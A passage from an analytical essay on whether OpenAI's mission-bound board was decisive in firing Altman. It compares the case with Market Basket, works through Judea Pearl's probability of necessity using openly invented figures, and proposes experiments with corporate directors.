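But they faced a different question from the old board, because they had seen from the staff revolt how much damage removing Altman could do. A director who feared AI and distrusted Altman as much as Toner did might still have thought that firing him again would destroy OpenAI. Sutskever had changed sides because he feared the first firing would do so.

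D'Angelo's position shows the problem most clearly. He voted to remove Altman in November, and less than four months later he was on the board that endorsed Altman. If Taylor's "we" included D'Angelo, he had reversed his decision, with no sign that he had stopped worrying about AI in between. Removing Altman had become more damaging, and the review may have changed D'Angelo's view of the evidence. Either change could also explain Taylor's and Summers's votes. Those two had also joined to end the crisis, under the agreement that brought Altman back, so they were unlikely to restart it by removing him.

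Market Basket is another reason not to infer much from a decision to keep someone after a revolt. Its directors supported Demoulas when he returned in 2014 and for years afterward, but a later board fired him for much the same conduct.

The new OpenAI board adopted governance guidelines, strengthened the conflict-of-interest policy, set up a whistleblower hotline and added committees, including one for mission and strategy. Ordinary directors who read Sutskever's memo in November 2023 might have done something similar, keeping Altman but watching him more closely. But any board recovering from such a public mess would probably have tightened its rules, whatever it thought of him.

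### Estimating the chance that the difference mattered

In *Probabilities of Causation* (1999), the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined a quantity that fits this problem, the probability of necessity. It is the chance that a result would not have happened without a certain cause, given that both occurred.

Imagine 100 boards with a mission like OpenAI's, each holding the same evidence against its chief executive, and suppose that 60 of them would dismiss him. Now imagine that the same 100 boards were ordinary ones, and that only 20 would. If those 20 are all among the original 60, the other 40 dismissals happened only because the boards were bound to a mission. The probability of necessity is then

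(0.6 − 0.2) / 0.6 ≈ 0.67

If a mission-bound board dismissed its chief executive, there is about a 67 percent chance that an ordinary board would have kept him. That estimate uses invented figures of 60 and 20 percent, and nobody has measured either.

The calculation also makes two assumptions. One is that the mission explains the whole gap between 60 and 20. In practice we would have to compare two groups of boards, and the mission-bound ones might also be less experienced. Sutskever partly blamed inexperience for the rushed process at OpenAI. If inexperience explains some of the gap, 67 percent is too high.

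The other assumption is that a mission never leads a board to keep someone it would otherwise dismiss. Campbell, the OpenAI safety worker, wanted Altman back because she feared the staff would go to Microsoft, and a board bound to a mission might keep a chief executive for a similar reason. If 5 of the 20 boards would have done so had they been bound to a mission, only 15 of the 60 dismissals would have happened anyway, and the probability would rise to 45 out of 60, or 75 percent. So if the first assumption holds, 67 percent is the lowest possible answer for these inputs.

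Other inputs give very different answers:

| Mission-bound boards that would dismiss | Ordinary boards that would dismiss | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 17% |
| 60% | 20% | 67% |
| 60% | 5% | 92% |
| 6% | 2% | 67% |

Readers who give more weight to Market Basket and BP will find the first row most plausible, while those who give more weight to how rarely boards fire successful people will prefer the third. The last row gives the same answer as the second because only the ratio between the two rates matters. The mission could therefore have been decisive even if nearly every board of either kind would have kept Altman.

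An experiment could replace the invented numbers. Researchers could give several hundred experienced directors the same file on a chief executive, with screenshots and executives' complaints like those at OpenAI, and ask whether they would keep, warn, suspend or dismiss him. Some directors, chosen at random, would read that the company is a nonprofit with a public mission, and the rest that it answers to shareholders. The researchers could separately vary whether the file says the company's product might cause a disaster. That would help distinguish the effect of a duty to the mission from the effect of beliefs about risk. The results would need caution, because dismissing someone in a hypothetical case is easier than doing it in a real one and facing his colleagues and investors.

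Records from real boards would avoid that problem. Researchers could compare the boards of hospitals and charities with those of ordinary companies that received similar complaints. They would need to include boards that received serious complaints and kept the chief executive, though outsiders seldom hear about those cases. The most useful records on the four OpenAI directors are probably WilmerHale's notes of its interviews with the old board. The lawyers began work three weeks after the firing, when the directors could still remember whether they had considered a warning and, if so, why they decided against it.
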